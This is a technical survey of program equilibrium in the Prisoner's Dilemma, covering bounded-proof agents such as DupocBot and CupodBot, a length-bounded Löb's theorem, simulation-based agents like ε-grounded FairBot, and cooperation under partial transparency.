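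PrudentBot's mistake is that it tests only how the opponent's current move depends on PrudentBot. Tit for tat's current move is already fixed, so PrudentBot's present move can affect only later ones. A prudent modal agent for the repeated game would have to prove how the opponent's later moves depend on its own present move. It could do this by proving how the opponent would play against two third parties, one that continues to cooperate after the moves so far and one that defects in the current round. It would then have to compare the total payoffs the two would earn from the current round on. Against tit for tat, the comparison favours cooperation in rounds 1 to 9 and defection in round 10. Unlike FairBot and PrudentBot, such an agent would have to use the sizes of the payoffs as well as proofs about the opponent's moves.

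## Cooperation when proofs must be short

### A limit on the search

FairBot defects if no proof exists that its opponent cooperates. No program can follow this rule just by searching. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, for example, so a program that checked every possible proof in order of length would run forever without making a move. The rules of the game could count a program that never halts as defecting, but someone watching it run could not tell whether it was about to find a proof.

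DupocBot(k) is a version of FairBot that can be run as a program. It checks every text of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. There are finitely many such texts, so it always makes a move. CupodBot(k) searches in the same way for a proof that its opponent defects against it, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise.

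The limit matters even against the simplest opponents. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, 2022) gives the example of CupodBot(10) against DefectBot. DefectBot's code makes it obvious that it defects, but a formal proof of this takes more than ten characters, so CupodBot(10) cooperates and gets 0. CupodBot(10⁹) can use proofs of up to about 200,000 pages, so it finds a proof and defects. DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot if its limit is too small. But if its proof system is sound, DupocBot is unexploitable at every limit, for the same reason as FairBot.

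Two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate with each other if k is large enough, but this result is harder to predict. The programs seem to face the same infinite regress as two FairBots, and no text of k characters could contain an endless proof, which suggests that both would defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In later talks to about a hundred computer scientists, about 95 per cent predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

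### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem is enough to show that two FairBots cooperate, but not that two copies of DupocBot(k) do. To apply it, we would need to prove that DupocBot(k) cooperates if there is any proof that it does, and the code guarantees this only for proofs of up to k characters. The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the proof it shows to exist, so that proof may be too long for DupocBot(k) to find.

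Critch therefore proved a version that keeps track of length, and published it in a journal in 2019. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Let S be a proof system, let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let n = f(k) be a limit that depends on k. The theorem states:

If S ⊢ "for every k, □ₙp(k) → p(k)", then there is a threshold K such that S ⊢ "for every k > K, p(k)".

The theorem has four conditions:

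- S can express every computable function, as PA can.
- S writes numbers compactly, so that k takes about log₂ k characters. The traditional notation of PA fails this condition because it writes 5 as a zero with five symbols in front of it, but binary notation meets it.
- S allows abbreviations, so that a proof needs to write out a long expression only once.
- The function f is computable and grows fast enough. Let E(n) be the length S needs to verify a proof of n characters. Then f(k) must outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

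Logarithms appear because a single proof can cover all values of k. To apply it to one particular k, we add a few lines that contain that number. Written in binary, a trillion has 40 digits and 10¹⁰⁰ has 333. As k grows, the proof therefore gets longer much more slowly than the limit does, and it eventually fits within the limit.

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem. Let m be a second limit that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(m) stays well below n. Let ψ(k) be a sentence that S proves equivalent to □ₘψ(k) → p(k). S then proves each line below for all sufficiently large k.

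| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ₘψ(k) → □ₙp(k) | A proof of ψ(k), and a proof that it exists, together yield a proof of p(k) that fits within n |
| 2 | □ₙp(k) → p(k) | Hypothesis of the theorem |
| 3 | □ₘψ(k) → p(k) | From 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ψ(k) | Definition of ψ, from 3 |
| 5 | □ₘψ(k) | Applying the general proof of line 4 to one k takes about log k characters, which fits within m |
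| 6 | p(k) | From 3 and 5 |

Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself, and let n = k. The code guarantees □ₖp(k) → p(k), so two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate once k exceeds the threshold. Each gets 3, and they are in program equilibrium, as two FairBots are.

### Programs with different limits

Players who write their programs separately will probably choose different limits. If writing down the opponent's limit takes more than k characters, DupocBot(k) cannot prove anything about this opponent, because a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves.

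Critch solves this by raising the search limit from k to k + G(ℓ), where G increases with the length ℓ of the opponent's code. If E(n) is proportional to n, then G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² satisfies his conditions. For an opponent of a thousand characters, this adds seven million characters to the limit. He calls a program G-fair if S can verify that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof within this limit that its opponent cooperates. According to his theorem, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both values of k are large enough.

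A program has to be readable to benefit from this. If an opponent always cooperates but its code is so complicated that any proof that it cooperates exceeds the length limit, DupocBot defects.

FairBot is only the simplest modal agent. In 2022, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* said it was still unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to establish limited-proof versions of all the others.

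### Outcomes that defeat intuition

CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone and seems more generous than DupocBot. Two CupodBots with a large k still defect against each other, as two FairBots with the reversed default do.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* draws a lesson for companies and other organisations that can inspect each other's rules. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they open their records, each may expect the other to defect, and so defect itself. The paper advises organisations to adopt DupocBot's rule, cooperating once they know that the other side will, before they become transparent. Their representatives could then inspect each other's rules and sign a statement predicting cooperation. The statement would be self-fulfilling,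 though not an enforceable contract. The analogy is loose, since organisations do not search for formal proofs, but the paper cites research on self-fulfilling expectations in schools, currency markets and international relations.

The paper's other examples concern programs that reason about conditionals. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A conditional is true whenever its second part is true, so a few extra lines turn a proof that both cooperate into the proof each program needs. Applying the bounded theorem with n = k/2 leaves half of the length limit k for these lines. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot and is unexploitable.

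DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent") looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. An exercise in the paper, marked as easy, wrongly gives mutual cooperation as the outcome against CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when k is large enough, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, from which it gets 5. Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent does. The conditional is then equivalent to "p or q", so a short proof of p could be extended by a few lines to prove "p or q", which would make DIMCID defect. S can verify this from the code, so p follows from the bounded theorem, whatever the opponent does.

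The table gives the outcomes when both programs have the same large limit, with the row program's move first.

| | CooperateBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | C, C | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | C, D | D, D | undecided | D, D |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | C, C | undecided | C, C | D, D |
| **DIMCID** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

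Cooperation of this kind is possible even when neither agent is certain to cooperate. One variant of DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When k is large, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if they randomise independently. For q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

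### DupocBot against CupodBot

Without a limit on proof length, FairBot gets 5 against its reversed counterpart because PA cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof. This argument fails for DupocBot and CupodBot, because PA can prove that a sentence has no proof of up to k characters by checking every text up to that length. The outcome of their match was therefore still a conjecture in 2022.

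*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* points out a gap in a symmetry argument that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates. The argument is that exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, so the two should make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. But the exchange leaves the proof checker unchanged. If arithmetic represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for instance, a proof about one move may be shorter than the corresponding proof about the other, so one program's search could succeed where the other's failed.

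Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by designing a proof system in which the two moves are interchangeable. Their system S is PA with two extra constants, one for each move, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two constants throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

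The exchange also has to work for statements about programs. S represents each program as a number, and exchanging only the constants would leave that number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program using the two constants, so that exchanging them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. Every search then succeeds exactly when its mirror image does, so any program and its mirror image make opposite moves against each other.

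DupocBot(k) therefore defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates, for payoffs of 5 and 0. Unlike the results from the bounded version of Löb's theorem, this one holds for every k. However, it depends on the symmetry of S, and a less symmetrical proof system could give a different outcome.

### Proving that a search failed

Some outcomes depend on whether one program can prove that another program's search for a proof fails. When the search does fail, this can always be proved in S by checking every text within the length limit and showing that none is the proof being sought. But a proof by such exhaustive checking is enormous, and there may be no short one.

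Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, so the statement it had proved would be false, which is impossible if S is sound. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects against itself" is true, but its shortest proof must have more than k symbols, or AntiBot would have found it.

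This can leave a match undecided, as with CupodTrollBot and DupocBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof, of up to k symbols, that its opponent is CupodBot. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot(k) needs a proof of up to k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

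S is sound, so we know that the search fails, but S cannot prove its own soundness. If S had a short proof of a contradiction, it could prove any statement in a few more lines, including that DupocBot is CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot would defect. A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates therefore has to rule out proofs of a contradiction up to roughly k symbols long.

Let Con(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, and Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. If DupocBot(k) found the proof it needs, S could prove Con(n) in only slightly more than n symbols, for an n just below k. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether such short proofs exist. They call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no solution. If none exist, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodTrollBot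 gets 0. If DupocBot finds the proof it needs, each gets 3.

Of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program with itself, Duclaux and colleagues settle 69. The other nine depend on searches of this kind. One is CupodBot against CIMCIC, which has three possible outcomes:

- If CIMCIC proves that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC finds no such proof but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
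- If neither finds a proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

PrudentBot has the same problem. With no limit on proof length, it used the stronger system PA+1 to prove that an opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that runs both tests in S with the same limit k. This version defects against CooperateBot, as intended. But if its opponent is DupocBot or another PrudentBot, it must prove that the opponent's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Both programs cooperate if a short enough proof exists and defect otherwise, so it is unknown whether this PrudentBot cooperates even with itself.

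If DupocBot's limit is exponentially larger than CupodTrollBot's, the proof that goes through every text CupodTrollBot checks will fit within DupocBot's limit, so DupocBot finds it and cooperates. The nine undecided outcomes all assume that both programs have the same limit.

In games with more than two moves, the problem arises in designing the program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* adds a third move, encroachment, to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2, while mutual encroachment gives both players 0. A sensible program might cooperate if it can prove that both will cooperate, otherwise defect if it can prove that both will defect, and otherwise encroach. But it reaches the second search only if the first fails, so a proof that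 both will defect must also show that the first search fails. The paper leaves open how to construct such a program.

### Checking the results by computer

These arguments are easy to get wrong by hand, as the DIMCID exercise showed, so Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean 4. A. M. Berns had already formalised modal agents in Lean, but without limits on proof length. Language models wrote most of the new formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines over two months, following the researchers' design. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, verifies every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the models, though they still have to check that ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and program behaviour, mean what they should.

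About 96,000 lines concern a single step in the bounded version of Löb's theorem: showing that S can verify its own proofs with proofs of limited length. Critch had argued that E(n) should be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, and the 2022 paper assumed this. Duclaux and colleagues prove that E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem because the argument applies E only to lengths that are powers of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k.

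### How large the limit must be

Nobody has calculated how large k must be for two copies of DupocBot(k) to cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Duclaux and colleagues do not calculate a threshold even for DupocBot against CooperateBot.

The degree-16 bound is too loose to suggest a practical value for k. If we ignore all constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k for every k from 3 to about 3 × 10³², and no computer could store a text of that many characters. The real threshold may be far lower, since the bound is only an upper limit on proof length.

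In September 2026, Levine listed calculating an explicit threshold as an open problem. Solving it would require choosing a specific proof system and coding, showing that they meet the conditions of Critch's theorem, and applying a repaired version of the argument for cooperation. A bound with explicit constants would give a proof-length limit sufficient for cooperation, whereas the theorem shows only that one exists. As a first step, Levine suggested running limited searches in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

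Even with a modest threshold, running time would still be a problem. The number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length, and there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of a thousand binary digits. If each step reduces the payoff by about a trillionth, as Fortnow suggests, checking every string of forty binary digits would reduce it by about two-thirds, even at one step per string. Duclaux and colleagues therefore determine outcomes by proving theorems about the programs instead of running the searches.

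*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* notes that the bounded theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so a program does not have to check texts alphabetically. If both programs begin with the proof that they cooperate, they find it in a fraction of a second. The paper conjectures that an ordinary computer could run two such programs with the search methods of existing proof software, but leaves open how much their code could differ. Against DefectBot, there is no proof of cooperation to start with, so DupocBot still has to check every text within its limit before it defects.

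## Simulating the opponent instead of proving

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code instead of searching for a proof. The simplest program of this kind simulates the match it is about to play, cooperates if the opponent cooperates in the simulation, and defects otherwise. It works well if only one player uses it. If Row submits it and Column can read it before choosing a program, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column cooperates.

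If both players submit this program, neither program ever makes a move. Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on forever, so no run ever returns a result. If the rules count a program that never halts as defecting, each player gets 1.

### A small chance of cooperating at once

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress by adding one line to the program. The result, ε-grounded FairBot, follows two steps:

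- With a small probability ε, cooperate without examining the opponent.
- Otherwise, run the opponent against this program and copy its move.

When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of nested simulations. Each copy in the chain cooperates immediately with probability ε, which ends the chain. The copy that simulated it then cooperates too, and so on up to the original programs, so both cooperate with certainty. The probability of exactly n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε, so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 1/10, this is 9.

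The added line also settles which outcome occurs. Two players who each commit to matching the other's move could both cooperate or both defect. Let x and y be the probabilities that Row's and Column's programs cooperate. Simple copying requires only that x = y. With the added line,

1 − x = (1 − ε)(1 − y) and 1 − y = (1 − ε)(1 − x).

Each program's probability of defecting must be smaller than the other's unless both are zero, so the only solution is x = y = 1.

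### How small ε must be

Suppose Row submits ε-grounded FairBot, and Column submits a program that cooperates with it with probability c. Row's program runs Column's separately from the actual match, with fresh random numbers. Row therefore cooperates with probability r = ε + (1 − ε)c, independently of the move Column's program actually makes. Column's expected payoff is

3cr + 5(1 − c)r + (1 − c)(1 − r) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c².

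DefectBot has c = 0 and gets 1 + 4ε, which is at most 3 when ε ≤ 1/2. But Column may do better by defecting only some of the time. The payoff curve bends downwards and has slope 1 − 3ε at c = 1, so full cooperation is Column's best reply exactly when ε ≤ 1/3. At ε = 0.4, for example, DefectBot gets 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six gets about 3.02.

The same limit follows if Column's program defects with a very small probability q. Column gains 2 whenever it defects against a cooperator. Row's program observes a defection with probability (1 − ε)q and defects in return, which lowers Column's payoff by 3. Column does not benefit from defecting if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 1/3.

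*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the limit as 2/3 because it uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for one-sided defection. Defecting then gains 1 instead of 2, and 1 ≤ 3(1 − ε) gives ε ≤ 2/3. The two results are consistent, but the higher limit would be unsafe with a payoff of 5, since DefectBot would get about 3.67 at ε = 2/3.

A smaller ε gives defectors less, but makes the chain of simulations longer.

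| ε | Average simulations against a copy | Own payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Unlike FairBot, the program can be exploited at every positive ε, though the player can make DefectBot's gain over mutual defection as small as they like.

Filan (2026), in *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, calls the long chains wasteful because the programs keep simulating each other without producing new information. Oesterheld replies that a program could analyse the opponent's code before running it. If it recognised another ε-grounded FairBot, it could draw the length of the chain at random and skip the nested runs. It could even skip the draw here, because a chain that starts with cooperation and then only copies always ends in cooperation.

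### Simulation as a repeated game

ε-grounded FairBot does within a single play what tit for tat does over many rounds. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, each simulation above it to a later one, and the actual match to the last. The chance 1 − ε of a further simulation plays the part of the discount factor δ.

The numbers also match when δ = 1 − ε. Tit for tat is a best reply to itself when δ is at least 2/3, which means ε is at most 1/3. Steady defection against it earns a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives an average of 1 + 4ε per round, which is what DefectBot gets against ε-grounded FairBot.

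But the correspondence is not exact for every strategy. At δ = 0.6, alternating between defection and cooperation against tit for tat averages 3.125 per round. The equivalent program at ε = 0.4, which simulates its opponent and does the opposite, averages only about 2.89. In the repeated game, the alternating player defects exactly when tit for tat cooperates. The two programs run their simulations separately, so their chains of simulations usually differ in length, and one program's defection no longer always coincides with the other's cooperation.

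### Longer histories and more players

Oesterheld's construction turns other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, but only if they depend only on the opponent's last move. It doesn't work for grim trigger, which has to remember every earlier round.

The construction also fails with three or more players if each program simulates all the others. With three players, each run starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new runs. If ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of ever halting is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9 for ε = 1/10.

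They solve this by fixing the depth in advance. Each program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on copies of the list with the first 1, 2, ..., T numbers removed. The simulated programs count fewer earlier rounds, so no chain of simulations is deeper than T. Their moves form a history of T rounds, and the program can apply any strategy to that history, including grim trigger. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, because its list doesn't show how many numbers were removed.

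Different branches repeat the same simulations many times. If two or more of the programs have an ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. Storing each result for reuse makes the expected time finite, and it grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the strategy itself is quick to compute.

If all the programs receive the same list, they agree on the depth and on the simulated history. A player's expected payoff is then ε times the total payoff in a repeated game with discount factor 1 − ε. This gives a folk theorem. For small enough ε, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their floor, including payoffs that require coordinated moves. Programs may also have private random numbers, but the strategies used to prove this theorem punish any program that uses them.

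### What separate randomness rules out

Without a shared list, each program draws its own depth, and some payoffs cannot be achieved. This is because a program can decide whether to defect using a random number that comes after those that set its depth. All simulations of the program within one run share that number, so it defects in all of them or in none, and a long simulated history is no better evidence than a single move. If the program defects with probability q, its opponents detect this with probability at most q, and not necessarily when it actually defects.

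This makes a difference even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the players aim for Column always to cooperate and Row to cooperate with probability 2/5, for payoffs of 4.2 and 1.2. Programs that compare texts can sustain this, because Column gets more than 1. Programs that run separate simulations cannot, because Column profits from defecting with a small probability q. Defecting raises Column's payoff from 1.2 to 2.6, while the harshest punishment, which is for Row to defect, lowers it from 1.2 to 0. Column therefore gains about 1.4q and loses at most about 1.2q. Cooper and colleagues' general criterion rules out every point on this edge of the Pareto frontier where Column gets less than 1.5, whereas comparing texts works down to 1.

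The folk theorem does hold without shared randomness in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game when T is 4, because cooperating adds 3 to the opponent's payoff and defecting adds 1 to the defector's own, whatever the other player does. When T is 5, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the payoffs can't be split this way.

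Other simulation-based programs can do better in particular games. In one example, a player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player, who receives double. The second player can keep all $6 or return $4. The programs described so far cannot sustain sending and returning, because the second player gains $4 by keeping everything and loses only $2 when punished. The second player can instead submit a program that always returns $4, without simulating anyone. The first player's program can then safely run it twice, with independent random numbers, and send the money only if it returns $4 both times. A program that keeps all $6 with a small probability q fails this test with probability of almost 2q, which is enough to make greed unprofitable.

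However, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot reach every payoff in the folk theorem for program games, as long as they don't punish by refusing to halt. In the counterexample, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. CliqueBots can sustain 10 each, and so can simulations with shared randomness. Without shared randomness, the two pirates who are supposed to hire lawyers detect a defection independently, so one may hire a lawyer when the other doesn't, and a single lawyer doesn't stop a defector. Pirate 1 can therefore defect with probability 3/4 and expect more than 10.6, whatever the others do.

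The argument extends to all such programs because each detects only defections at depths lower than its own. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose it defects at depth t and beyond. To deter this, pirate 2's program must detect the defection with probability at least 3/4, so it must reach depth t + 1 at least that often. But pirate 2's program could also defect from depth t + 1 on, and to deter that, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the assumption that t is the greatest such depth. It is still an open question which payoffs simulation-based programs can reach without shared randomness.

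### Simulating both players together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) instead study a single device that simulates the whole match and shows both players the result before they act. The simulated players have access to the same device, so they too see a simulation before they act, and so on. At each level, the device runs a further simulation with probability p; otherwise, the players act immediately.

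A single level of simulation would not lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who had watched the simulation would know they were in the real match, where their moves could no longer influence the opponent, so they would defect. The simulated players would foresee this and have no reason to cooperate either.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game with unlimited levels is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discount factor p, meaning that any pair of strategies gives the same expected payoffs in both games once totals in the repeated game are multiplied by 1 − p. The result assumes that players cannot distinguish a simulation from the real match, care only about payoffs in the real match, and see the results of all the simulations below them.

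The first step of the proof is to take a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p and change it so that only the last round counts. The last round comes after exactly k others with probability pᵏ(1 − p), which is also the weight of that round's payoff in the original game, so the expected payoffs are the same. The second step is to note that the deepest simulation finishes first and the real match last, so the players move in the same order and with the same information as in the changed game.

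The equivalence also holds from the point of view of a player in the middle of the chain. Suppose p = 0.99, both players use grim trigger, and a player has seen only cooperation so far. There is a 1 per cent chance that this is the real match, in which case defecting raises the payoff from 3 to 5. Otherwise, the players at the levels above see the defection and defect too, which lowers the real payoff from 3 to 1. Defecting changes the expected payoff by 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.96. For general p, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p ≥ 1/2, which is grim trigger's threshold in the repeated game. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to one's own position, but most of the proposed rules give the same result in this case.

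Since the games are equivalent, this one has the same problems as the repeated game. If the device can run at most ten levels, players who have watched ten simulations know that their match is real, so they defect, and backward induction leads to defection at every level. With unlimited levels, the folk theorem applies, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as are arrangements that favour one player. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to the device only if they all do better than they would without it, because players can be simulated only if they hand over their decision to a program. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about how the game comes to be played and does not follow from the theorem.

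Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared randomness as, very roughly, a version of this device that the players run for themselves.

### When one program simulates and the other proves

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods, but Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let A mean "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot" and B mean "ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot". PA proves each line.

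| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | Code of FairBot |
| 2 | A → B | ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot |
| 3 | □B → B | From 1 and 2 |
| 4 | B | Löb's theorem, from 3 |

FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates in return. Against CIMCIC, Löb's theorem isn't needed, because line 2 already says that if CIMCIC cooperates, so does its opponent, which is the kind of statement CIMCIC looks for.

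PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 1 + 4ε, while ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε. Oesterheld changes the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two bots then cooperate if θ ≤ 1 − ε.

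With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and are in program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3 with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. These proofs don't account for limits on proof length, which matter most for PrudentBot.

### The two methods compared

Simulation requires less knowledge of the opponent than proof does, because a program only has to be able to run the opponent's code against itself, not understand it. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas running one is routine.

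Simulation also usually takes less computation. If each step reduces the payoff by about a trillionth, as Fortnow assumes, a hundred runs of a million steps each would use up about 0.01 per cent of the payoff, while an exhaustive search for even a short proof could use up most of it. The advantage disappears if the opponent is slow. To simulate DupocBot, for instance, a program has to carry out DupocBot's entire proof search. An opponent that never halts can also keep the simulating program from moving, unless the rules provide a time limit or a default move. Proof has the advantage when the programs are already written to look in the right place, because the length of the proof doesn't depend on ε.

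Like proof, simulation is unaffected by an added space in the opponent's code. But if an opponent cooperates with probability 0.95, FairBot always defects because there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, while ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 1/10 cooperates with probability 0.955. ε-grounded FairBot is therefore more tolerant of small faults, but it lacks FairBot's guarantee of never cooperating with a defector.

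Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said he was unsure how serious a fault this is, because a player might choose at random from the series of programs that starts with CooperateBot. Each later program in the series tests its opponent against the previous one. If the player chose CooperateBot with probability 1/10, PrudentBot would average 1.4, while ε-grounded FairBot would get 3 from every program in the series. Filan objected, much as Barasz and colleagues had argued, that most things a program meets are not strategic agents. Oesterheld agreed that it would be better to exploit CooperateBot while still cooperating robustly with copies, but thought this would be hard to do by simulation.

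Filan also suggested a program that looks for a proof first and simulates the opponent only if it finds none. It could cooperate quickly with opponents whose code is easy to analyse and still cooperate with those it can only simulate. But its search would need a strict limit, because an opponent that simulates it has to run the search as well.

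## Partial, outdated and unreliable inspection

Every program so far has received its opponent's complete, current and genuine source code. In practice, a player may know only roughly what kind of program the opponent uses, or may have seen only an earlier version or a text that the opponent doesn't run. Program equilibria depend on players being unable to change their program without also changing what the opponent's program reads. Each of these defects weakens that link.

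### Beliefs instead of source code

Duclaux and colleagues describe partial knowledge with a transparency map τ. Both players choose from the same finite set of programs. Each program receives a belief, a probability distribution over this set, instead of the opponent's code. If Column submits program π, Row's program receives the belief τ(π).

If τ(π) always gives probability 1 to π, the game is the ordinary program game. If τ(π) is the same for every π, Row's program gets no information about its opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. A map between these extremes might reveal only that the opponent searches for proofs, by spreading the probability evenly over all programs that do.

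Programs designed to read an opponent's complete source code need a rule for acting on uncertain beliefs about it. Duclaux and colleagues adapt each program so that it considers every possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of those with which it would cooperate. It cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution level. DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation when adapted in this way. If it assigns most of the probability to cooperative programs but the actual opponent defects, DupocBot cooperates and gets the lowest payoff.

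### Deviations that the opponent cannot detect

Two programs of Row's look the same to Column if τ assigns them the same belief. Suppose Row plans to submit a program that will receive a certain belief about Column. Row has undetectable deviations if, whatever that program and belief are, for each move the set contains a program that makes that move on that belief and looks the same to Column as the planned one.

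Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and don't choose their programs at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so partial transparency adds nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. If Row cooperated in equilibrium, Row could switch to a program that defects but looks the same to Column. Column's program would receive the same belief as before and make the same move, so Row would gain.

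In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in any equilibrium where at least one of them can deviate undetected. If Row can, Row defects. Column would then get 0 by cooperating but could get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so Column defects too.

A player has undetectable deviations only if every group of programs that look alike to the opponent contains at least one program for each move. With eight programs and two moves, this means the opponent can distinguish at most four groups. Under full transparency, each group contains a single program, so no player has undetectable deviations. The theorem doesn't imply that cooperation is possible whenever deviations are detectable, because the opponent's program must also respond to what it detects.

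### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs. A program received 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector. Four of the programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and the other four simulate how the opponent would play against a third program.

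| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | The opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |

The belief gives most weight to the actual opponent, and the weight of every other program falls exponentially with its distance from that opponent. One family of maps uses a behavioural distance, which is the number of the eight programs that the two programs being compared would treat differently. The other uses a syntactic distance, which is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

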